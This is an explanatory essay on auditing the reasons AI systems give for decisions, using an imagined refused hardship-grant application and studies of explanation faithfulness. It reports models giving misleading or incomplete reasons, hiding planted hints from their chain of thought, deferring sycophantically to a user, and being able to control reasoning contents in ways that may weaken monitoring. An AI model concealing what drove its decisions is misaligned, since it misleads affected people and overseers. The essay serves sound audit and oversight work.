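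Breyer's doubt about the value of the answers still applies. If someone later asks a language model why it refused Ms Osei, it will generate new text from whatever input it is given at that point. An auditor would do better to rerun her application with one fact changed, using the same version of the model and the same settings. That creates a comparator identical to Ms Osei in every respect but one. Prosecutors can nearly always point to some other difference between two jurors, but the council couldn't do that here. The test requires the council to keep the old model available.

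### What the checks miss

A false reason can pass each check:

| Check | What the auditor needs | False reason that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dated letter and decision log | One composed immediately after the decision |
| Comparators | Files and outcomes for everyone who had only a quote | One that happens to fit every past outcome |
| Match with the record | Inputs, instructions and drafts | One based on a fact the system received but ignored |
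| Stability | Every explanation of the decision | One copied from the first letter each time |

Checks that depend on a lawsuit can also take far too long. Miller-El spent 17 years on his claim, and of the 23 judges involved, 16 found no violation and six found one. An applicant with rent arrears can't wait that long, so the council should run the checks routinely on batches of decisions, without waiting for a complaint.

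The most serious gap in the four checks is that they miss a bad reason applied consistently. Suppose the council refuses everyone who has only a quote, tells them so at once, keeps perfect records and never changes its account. Its letters would pass all four checks, and the reason in them would be true. But the rule could still be indefensible for the disabled tenant whose only repairer sends invoices after payment. She would have to challenge the policy itself, arguing that it is unreasonable or that it unlawfully disadvantages disabled people.

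A stated reason can fit every past decision even when a hidden reason produced them. For example, the scoring model might ignore quotes and mark down one poor district, where local repairers issue only quotes, while repairers everywhere else issue invoices. Every applicant with only a quote would then lose, so no comparator would exist, and the council's stated reason would fit the past decisions as well as the real one. The auditor could tell which reason is real by resubmitting Ms Osei's application with the same quote and a postcode outside the district.

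## Testing an AI explanation by changing the facts

In a counterfactual test, an auditor resubmits an application with one fact changed and checks whether the decision changes as the stated reasons imply. If the council refused Ms Osei because a quote does not oblige her to pay, replacing the quote with an invoice should get her the grant, but changing her postcode should not. The auditor can check both without knowing how the model works.

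Researchers have built a general measure of faithfulness on this idea, called counterfactual simulatability. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict what a system will do in similar cases with different facts. Someone who has read a faithful letter to Ms Osei should be better at guessing which other applications the system refuses than someone who knows only that it refused hers. The measure doesn't depend on whether the observer likes the letter, so it avoids the main weakness of satisfaction surveys.

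### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a test with four steps:

1. A language model, which they call the reference model, reads a short description of a person and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether this employee is likely to leave soon. It also explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar person from the same dataset, who differs in one or two recorded facts.
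3. A second model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the reference model's first answer. It guesses how the reference model will answer for the second person, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The reference model answers the second question, and the researchers check both guesses.

They score the explanations by normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove:

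NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor guesses 70 of 100 altered cases correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations reduced the predictor's errors from 30 to 21. That is a net reduction, since they might have corrected fifteen guesses and spoiled six. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every guess correct, 0 means they didn't improve accuracy, and a negative score means the predictor did worse with them. Dividing by the original error rate adjusts for how hard the cases were to predict without explanations. A three-point rise from 94% to 97% halves the errors, so it gives an NSG of 0.50.

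For six of their seven datasets, Mayne and colleagues used real records as altered cases because invented ones can be impossible. When they tried an earlier method that changes one fact at a time, it produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Changing one fact at a time also can't show how a model combines facts.

The study tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, accuracy was between 64% and 75% without explanations and between 70% and 82% with them, depending on the reference model. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%.

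So even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors in place. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers estimated this limit for two of the models. The highest NSG any predictor could have reached was 78% for one and 91% for the other, but both scored about 35%.

### Whose explanation it is

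A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it had nothing to do with how the reference model decided. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had joined less than two years earlier, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the altered version of the case, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's new answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

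Across all the cases, the models' own explanations scored higher than the borrowed ones in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the borrowed explanations scored between 28% and 33%, about nine-tenths as much as the models' own. Most of the gain therefore came from information that an outsider could have worked out from the case and the answer.

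If a language model drafts the council's letters for decisions made elsewhere, a reader could predict other decisions fairly well from its reasons even if the model had no access to what produced this one. A good NSG is evidence that the letter is informative, but the council should compare it with the NSG of a letter by an outside model that saw the same file. Only the difference between the two scores can suggest that the council's letter draws on the actual decision.

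### When every predictor is wrong

An average gain can hide some very bad explanations. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. (The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have guessed right otherwise, so the explanation may not be to blame every time.)

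One of these cases was a moral dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car could continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that it is generally better to stay on course than to swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that staying on course would kill the four women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

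Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the opposite answer. The men died in both versions, which fits a preference for saving women much better than a principle of inaction. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also reversed its answer to the same question.

Explanations were generally least informative on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. One model, Gemma 3 12B, scored −30% on the dilemmas, which means predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. A council should therefore test explanations on its own kind of decision, because a good score on medical records is weak evidence of how well a model explains its reading of "committed".

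Hidden prejudice doesn't seem to account for most of the misleading explanations. In the income dataset, they were more common when the altered case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both facts changed, this pair doesn't show which one mattered.

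### Looking for causes in ordinary conversations

The six datasets of real records listed between 8 and 13 facts about each person, so the researchers knew what might matter. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, almost anything in the text could cause an answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that searches for such causes automatically.

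CHIVE starts by collecting 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge model then rates how well these experiments support the proposed cause of the behaviour. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

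In one investigation, the model Gemma 3 27B explained code that produces random numbers from two inputs named "max" and "min", and misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one response. The arithmetic was the same, so the names had evidently caused the error.

Another model had to write a story about two television shows chosen from a list of 14. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its reasoning included the show's having been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it only four times. The stated reason was sensible, but the order of the list mattered far more. A system that reads benefit applications could also be affected by whether the invoice is the first or last attachment, which no caseworker would think to mention in a letter.

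Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into test questions. Each question is whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and no if it changed it by 15 or less. The researchers left out edits with effects in between. The wide gap makes the answers reliable, because with 30 responses to each version, a difference of 15 points can easily arise by chance. A council couldn't use the same thresholds, because if living in one district cut an applicant's chance of a grant by 15 points, the district would count as making no difference.

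The researchers used the questions to evaluate three tools that read a model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about that activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 made predictions either from the conversation alone or with one of the tools as well. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two of them made Gemini's predictions worse.

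The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The researchers tested only tools that read internal activity. They excluded methods that alter it because altering it comes close to running the experiment. Still, a supplier who offers to verify the council's letters by looking inside the model should first show that this works better than reading the file carefully.

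The models' own explanations of these odd behaviours didn't help predictors either, which seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks do. A model that classifies an employee from a list of facts can name the facts it relied on, but a model that misreads a piece of code may be unable to identify the word "max" as what misled it. Ms Osei's application is partly a list of facts and partly free text about her wheelchair, so neither result clearly applies to it.

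The researchers also trained two models on tens of thousands of questions about their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits, including on prompts of a different kind and on questions with a planted hint. On new investigations they roughly matched Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were both trained on the same data about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise matched Llama when both were trained on data about Llama. This experiment found no sign of the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. Any such advantage appears to be small, so an auditor with good records of a system's behaviour probably loses little by not asking the system about itself.

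### Whether a model knows what would change its answer

A council might be tempted to ask the language model for the smallest change that would have reversed a refusal, and put its answer in the letter, instead of having software search for that change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier work, such as *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), found that the changes models suggest usually do reverse their answers, but did not check whether a smaller change would have been enough.

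The researchers gave seven models tasks with very few facts, such as predicting from age and education alone whether someone earned more than $50,000. That task has only 1,920 possible combinations, so they could test each model on all of them and see exactly where its answers changed. When the models could suggest any change, 97% of their suggestions on this task reversed the answer, but many were far larger than necessary. In another task, OpenAI's o3 was asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it gave the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

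When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the share of suggested changes that reversed the answer on the income task fell to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the exact minimum only 15% of the time. If the suggested change were too large, Ms Osei's letter might tell her that she would have qualified with no savings, which is true but useless. If it were too small, the letter might tell her that an invoice for £580 would be enough, when it would leave her savings just over the limit.

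Random variation doesn't explain the failures. In a check on one model, 91% of its unsuccessful suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. The researchers also read 30 samples of another model's reasoning and found that none addressed how that model itself would answer, treating the decision as some other model's instead. Telling that model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

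Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear relationship with general ability. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence for their answer before editing the text, the edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but they succeeded less often. An instruction to "first identify the main reasons" could therefore make the council's letters less accurate even though they look better.

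All these models are now fairly old, and current ones may explain their own decisions more accurately. The council doesn't have to rely on that, because it can test an explanation before it sends the letter. If it is about to tell Ms Osei that an invoice would be enough, it can resubmit her file with an invoice and check whether the decision changes.

### Auditing the hardship system

In the better letter, the council told Ms Osei that her savings were over the limit, that a quote did not count, and that an invoice or a signed order would. By mentioning nothing else, it also implied that nothing else mattered. An auditor can turn all of this into altered applications:

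| Change to her application | Result the letter implies | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal every time | Chance plays a part |
| £1,000 invoice instead of the quote | Grant | The quote was not the reason, or not the only one |
| Signed order instead of the quote | Grant | The system rejects evidence that the council said it accepts |
| £580 invoice instead of the quote | Refusal | The system looks for an invoice but doesn't do the subtraction |
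| Savings of £1,900, same quote | Grant | A quote counts against people who don't need it to qualify |
| No mention of the repair | Refusal | Mentioning the wheelchair harmed her |
| Different name | Refusal | The system reacts to names, perhaps as a sign of ethnicity or sex |
| Different district | Refusal | The system uses the district |

The last two tests can give false reassurance. If the system refuses everyone who has only a quote, changing the district can't affect the decision on Ms Osei's application, even if the district matters a great deal for people with invoices. The auditor therefore needs to vary the two facts together. Suppose one system follows the letter, a second looks only at the district, and a third requires both an invoice and an address in a favoured district.

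| Application | Follows the letter | Looks only at district | Requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, her district | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Invoice, her district | Grant | Refusal | Refusal |
| Quote, favoured district | Refusal | Grant | Refusal |
| Invoice, favoured district | Grant | Grant | Grant |

If the system requires both, changing only the document or only the district leads to another refusal. An auditor who had not thought of such a rule would learn that an invoice isn't enough, but would probably conclude that the district didn't matter. Changing both facts at once doesn't settle the question by itself either, because all three systems then pay the grant, leaving the same doubt as the case of the divorced Black executive. The auditor should therefore run all four applications. If both single changes fail and the double change succeeds, the system must be using the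 district as well as the document.

If each fact has two possible values, every added fact doubles the number of versions to test, so ten facts would need 1,024. An auditor can't test them all, and should start by varying the fact that supposedly decided the case together with legally protected characteristics or proxies for them, such as names and postcodes.

The details in each altered file also have to agree with each other. A new district means a new address on the bank statement and probably a different repairer, and a new name may suggest age and class as well as ethnicity. Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their edits because the edits changed more than one thing. The auditor can reduce this problem by using several names and several addresses in each district. The files should also look like real applications and be submitted in the same way as real ones, because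 a model that recognises an audit might behave differently during it. Mayne and colleagues found clear signs that a model had noticed the artificial setting in only six of more than 145,000 explanations.

The number of runs the auditor needs depends on the system. A scoring model with fixed weights gives the same result every time, so one run of each version is enough. A language model may give different results for the same version, so the auditor has to repeat each one. Thirty runs should show whether an invoice turns a near-certain refusal into a near-certain grant. But when about half the applications succeed, the auditor needs around 1,600 runs of each version to have a good chance of finding a difference of five percentage points in the success rate between districts. The auditor should spread those runs over many applicants' files, since a bias may appear only in close cases.

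### Correcting what the audit finds

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two faults that such an audit can uncover. An unsound explanation cites something that did not influence the decision, and an incomplete one omits something that did. They illustrate incompleteness with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept their other qualities, it chose the candidate who was now the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited her skills or age, but never her gender.

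When an explanation is incomplete, Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit it. Disclosing the missing factor would also complete the explanation, but that would be unacceptable if, for example, the model had chosen nurses by gender. In their method, a helper model lists the facts in the file and deletes any that the explanation doesn't give as a reason. The original model then decides again from what remains. On questions with a planted hint, this raised the NSG from −0.08 to 0.21 for one model and from −0.19 to 0.13 for another, although these estimates are rough because each is based on about 100 questions.

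The method would work well on Ms Osei's postcode, because the second decision couldn't depend on it if the first explanation didn't mention it. But the method could also delete her argument. If the first explanation read "Your savings exceed the £2,000 limit", the helper would remove the wheelchair repair and the quote, because the explanation mentioned neither. The model would then refuse her again because of her savings, and the explanation would be faithful this time but still ignore her case. To avoid this, the council should decide in advance which facts the system must consider, and let the helper remove only the rest.

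### Testing the letters on readers

An auditor who reruns applications checks the claims they found in the letter. Applicants may read the letter differently, so the council should also measure what they would predict from it. The council could show people a refused application and several altered versions, with and without the letter, ask them to guess the decision on each altered version, and calculate the NSG from their guesses.

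In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people, who saw a "robot" answer a yes-or-no question and then guessed its answer to an altered version. They guessed better after reading the robot's explanation, and so did two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already guessed well without them. The two models also benefited most on different kinds of alteration. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 points and stronger ones about five. In a check on one model, the NSG fell as the altered cases became less like the original.

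An NSG of 0.30 therefore means little unless the council also reports who made the predictions and which cases they were about. The choice of cases is easy to abuse. If every altered applicant had either a quote or an invoice for £1,000, a letter about quotes and invoices would score very well, even if the system also marked people down for their district. Someone outside the council should choose the cases without consulting the people who wrote the letters.

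Predictors can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had to predict how another model would classify texts, for example by the writer's emotion or a person's occupation. The predictors made little use of the explanations and mostly classified the texts themselves. On several datasets they were right more than 70% of the time when they were given only the names of the categories. In a test with three medical occupations, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The predictors scored exactly the same with both explanations.

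Hiding the category names didn't solve this, because explanations could then score well just by revealing them. A dummy explanation that only revealed the names scored higher than every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy for comparison and using more cases in which the model under test makes mistakes.

The same thing would happen at the council, where a predictor who knows the grant policy can work out who ought to get a grant and will be right whenever the system follows the policy. The test should therefore include many cases in which the system departed from it. Every predictor should also see the published policy from the start, so that a letter can't raise its score by repeating it. Suppose readers guess 70% of decisions correctly with only the policy, 76% with a letter by an outside model, and 79% with the council's own letter. The council's letter has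 an NSG of 0.30 and the outside model's letter has 0.20, so only the remaining 0.10 could come from knowledge of how the system decided.

### Predictable reasons can still be unlawful

A decision can be wrong even when its explanation has a high NSG, because an explanation can faithfully describe a poor decision. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, every model averaged below 70% correct on the questions with known answers, though many of their explanations helped predict what the models would answer next.

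An explanation can also faithfully describe an unlawful rule. If the council's letter read "We refuse applicants with foreign names", anyone could predict the system's decisions from it, and the letter's NSG might be close to 1, but the council would still be breaking discrimination law. Similarly, the disabled tenant could still bring a legal challenge against the rule on quotes even if it passed every test in the audit.

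If a protected or suspicious fact affects the result, that doesn't always prove wrongdoing either. The district might matter because the council runs a separate, more generous fund in one part of town. In that case the explanation is incomplete, because the letter should have mentioned the fund. But more reruns can't show whether the council's powers allow it to treat the districts differently. The council has to justify the difference, and a reviewer or a court has to decide whether the justification is good enough.

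## Reasoning written before the answer, and training for accurate explanations

Rerunning Ms Osei's application shows how the council's system behaves. Courts also look for a record from the time of the decision. A language model that writes a chain of thought before it answers seems to produce such a record automatically. The model wrote the text before Ms Osei complained and before it wrote the word "refused". Writing reasons first also made the judges in Liu's experiments less biased.

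*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best case as a sort of "thought logging", in which the written steps feed back into the reasoning and are already in ordinary language. But this works only for systems that reason in written steps, so it would not help if a scoring model had refused Ms Osei.

Even when one model writes both the reasons and the answer, it may have settled on the answer first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Similarly, an officer who has privately decided to refuse can then fill in a decision form with reasons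 that support the refusal. Those reasons would be post-hoc even though the form was written before the refusal letter.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test for this, a model answers the same question twice, once with a hint pointing to a wrong answer and once without. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it. Researchers then report the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought mentions that influence.

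In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the answer in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

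Those models wrote out steps only when prompted to. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which get extra training to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model reported what influenced its answer.

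Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, with no clear relationship to size. The higher rates may not reflect progress since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its rate rose from 39% to 75%. Young attributes that rise to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

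The definition matters a lot. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method used a keyword search to accept any mention of the hint, then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 36% | 69% |
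| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

A model that wrote "The professor prefers C, but I will work it out myself" and then chose C could pass the keyword search without stating that the professor's preference influenced its answer. A council that searched its system's reasoning for the word "district" would have the same problem.

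The first row is particularly relevant to Ms Osei. If she reapplies with an invoice, her file may contain the earlier refusal, which could make the system more likely to refuse her again. On both measures, the models were less likely to disclose that they had repeated a supposed earlier answer than that they had used a stolen answer key.

When developers release a model, they now report on its reasoning, but they measure different things. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which sets out its tests of that model, describes the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it does next. A model can meet that standard by writing that it will refuse Ms Osei and then refusing her, whatever its grounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling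 what its reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This ability also weakens the comparison with a log, because an instruction such as "Do not discuss the applicant's district" might keep the district out of the reasoning without keeping it out of the decision.

### Altering the reasoning

Another test changes the chain of thought instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then had the models answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the written steps. How much the answers depended on those steps varied a lot between tasks.

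An auditor could stop the council's model after it writes "A quote does not oblige her to pay", replace that sentence with "A quote is enough to commit the money", and let the model finish. If it still refuses her, the original sentence may have had no effect on the decision.

The auditor would have to interpret either result carefully. If the decision stays the same, the edit may have blocked only one route to it. Barez and colleagues explain that a model often has several internal routes to the same answer. The model might also reasonably disregard the new sentence because it conflicts with the council's guidance. If the decision changes, the cause could be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, which can make its behaviour unpredictable.

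The two tests detect different faults. Altering the reasoning can reveal that a stated reason had no effect on the answer, and planting a hint can reveal that the reasoning omits something that did. A model could therefore pass the first test on the quote even if it had counted Ms Osei's postcode against her without saying so. If a model discloses a planted hint, the rest of its reasoning may still be unfaithful.

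### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough by itself to explain a model's answer. They consider it faithful only if each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the reasoning discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning follows proper standards such as logic or law. But they also accept that a model may reason badly. An accurate account of bad reasoning would fail the fourth condition, which seems better suited to a justification than to an explanation.

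Their main argument is that a language model processes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single line of text, so it can present at most one of several routes to an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a stored pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Models also make mistakes in their reasoning that they silently correct. For instance, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

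Many researchers nevertheless rely on the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The first version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), gave a broader figure of about 25%. Only 13 of the papers were on law or finance, and three of those relied on the reasoning in this way.

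*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose an officer reads a colleague's note in Ms Osei's file saying "probably a refusal", checks the policy, and refuses because of the quote. The note may have made the difference, but the policy could still have been the main reason, so the officer's written reasons would be incomplete but not invented. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but regard any notable amount as dangerous. How much an omission matters to Ms Osei depends on what was left out, since a colleague's opinion is fairly minor but her postcode would be serious.

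A stronger reply is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. The text is then part of the computation, like the written steps of a long multiplication. Barez and colleagues largely accept this and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. Anthropic had noticed that its models seldom used their unfaithful chains of thought to reach an answer, so it trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping that greater reliance on the written reasoning would make it more faithful. According to Young's summary, the gains were modest and levelled off.

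This reply doesn't help much with the hardship grants. A current model can subtract £1,000 from £2,600 and compare the result with £2,000 without writing anything. A claim involving a year of irregular wages and overlapping benefits would be different, because the model might need to write down the monthly totals. Even then, the written reasoning would be most reliable about the arithmetic. Deciding whether a quote commits money takes a single step, so the model could do it without writing anything and justify the decision afterwards.

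The council could test whether its model depends on the written reasoning by comparing the model's accuracy with the reasoning, without it, and with meaningless filler, such as dots, in its place. A drop in accuracy when the reasoning is removed wouldn't by itself prove that the words matter. In experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, models sometimes did better when they produced filler, apparently because the extra text let them do more computation.

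Barez and colleagues also consider whether they are asking more of models than of people, who rationalise too. One of their answers is that training can teach a model, even by accident, to separate what it thinks from what it says, which people don't normally learn to do. Judges are a partial exception, since the Chinese and American judges in the war crimes experiments largely wrote what their professions expected. Another answer is that the council may inspect its model, whereas nobody may inspect a judge's brain.

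### From the reasoning to the letter

Ms Osei won't normally see the chain of thought. She will get a letter, which may leave out something stated in the reasoning. Young searched the models' reasoning and their final answers separately for keywords about the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero.

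The evidence doesn't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The instructions told the models to select one answer but didn't ask them to disclose what had influenced it, and a short multiple-choice answer has little room for that. The presence of a keyword also doesn't prove that the model admitted relying on the hint. Still, the gap appeared in all 12 models, so a deployer shouldn't assume that the affected person will be told about an influence disclosed in the reasoning.

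Some omissions are harmless. Courts don't require judges to show every step, and a letter that listed every idea the model considered and dropped would make the point about the quote hard to find. But a letter is misleading if it omits something that helped decide the case. Suppose the reasoning reads "The applicant has complained twice, and her only evidence is a quote", and the letter mentions only the quote. Ms Osei can't object to the use of her complaints, and a reviewer who reads only the letter won't know to ask about them.

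The council may not have the full reasoning either. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, an unsigned post on longform.social, that model's programming interface leaves out its reasoning by default and supplies a summary on request. The summary may also omit things, so a deployer that wants the reasoning as a record should find out which version it can keep before buying a system.

The decision record should include the full text, marked as reasoning that the model wrote and not as proof of what led to the decision. A caseworker or a second model could compare it with the draft letter and flag any fact that counted against the applicant in one but not the other. This check would have flagged the two complaints. It can't detect an influence that both texts omit, so the council would still need to rerun applications with facts changed.

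### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Asking a model to be faithful has some effect, but training it seems to work much better. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps another model predict what the first would do in a different case. The idea resembles NSG, used here to improve explanations as well as to measure them. With planted hints, the method works like this:

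1. The model answers a question that includes a hint, such as a user's own opinion, and writes its reasoning. It also answers the question without the hint.
2. A second model reads the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the effect of the hint explicit. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the second model predicts correctly.
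4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The researchers score the predictions with a measure called the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A predictor that detects half of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 98% of the others as uninfluenced scores √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. One that never reports influence scores zero, even if it is usually right because hints rarely work. The measure also penalises reasoning that attributes an answer to a hint that made no difference, so a model can't score well by always reporting influence.

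On general-knowledge questions with hints, the training raised the G-mean for GPT-OSS-120B by about 35 points. On four other question sets, including one on professional law, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. In one of those four, the predictor detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

In one example, a woman had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and asked whether that was wrong. She said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model reasoned that the offence was minor and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but it still gave in to her opinion, saying it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The method rewards the model for admitting the influence but doesn't remove it, so a council would have to correct the influence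 separately.

Gains were much smaller without planted hints. Hase and Potts also had a model write variations on each question, such as asking for the least instead of the most or changing the subject. Training improved predictions about these variations by about two points at best. On the law questions, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, and the reasoning added nothing. Predictions did not improve on the general-knowledge questions.

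The gains also depended on how the hint was worded. One model's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer, such as a label marking it as incorrect. After this training, a model's explanation might therefore mention the influence of a note reading "Refuse", but not of one reading "Do not grant". Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted hints and their other variations, so a supplier's good score on hints is weak evidence about how the model will explain its reading of "committed".

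*Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) instead trains a model so that its answer depends strongly on its written steps. The method is designed for mathematics, formal logic and planning, where a step's validity can be checked against clear rules. It might suit the council's subtraction, but no such rule determines whether a quote commits money.

### Removing the cited evidence

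A deployer can also check reasons when it makes each decision, without retraining the model. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system to screen the alerts that banks' software raises about possible money laundering. A language model dismisses each alert, keeps it under watch or escalates it to an investigator. It must cite numbered items of evidence, such as transactions and policy extracts, and list any evidence that is missing or counts against its decision. A separate program rejects citations of items that don't exist and figures that don't match the evidence.

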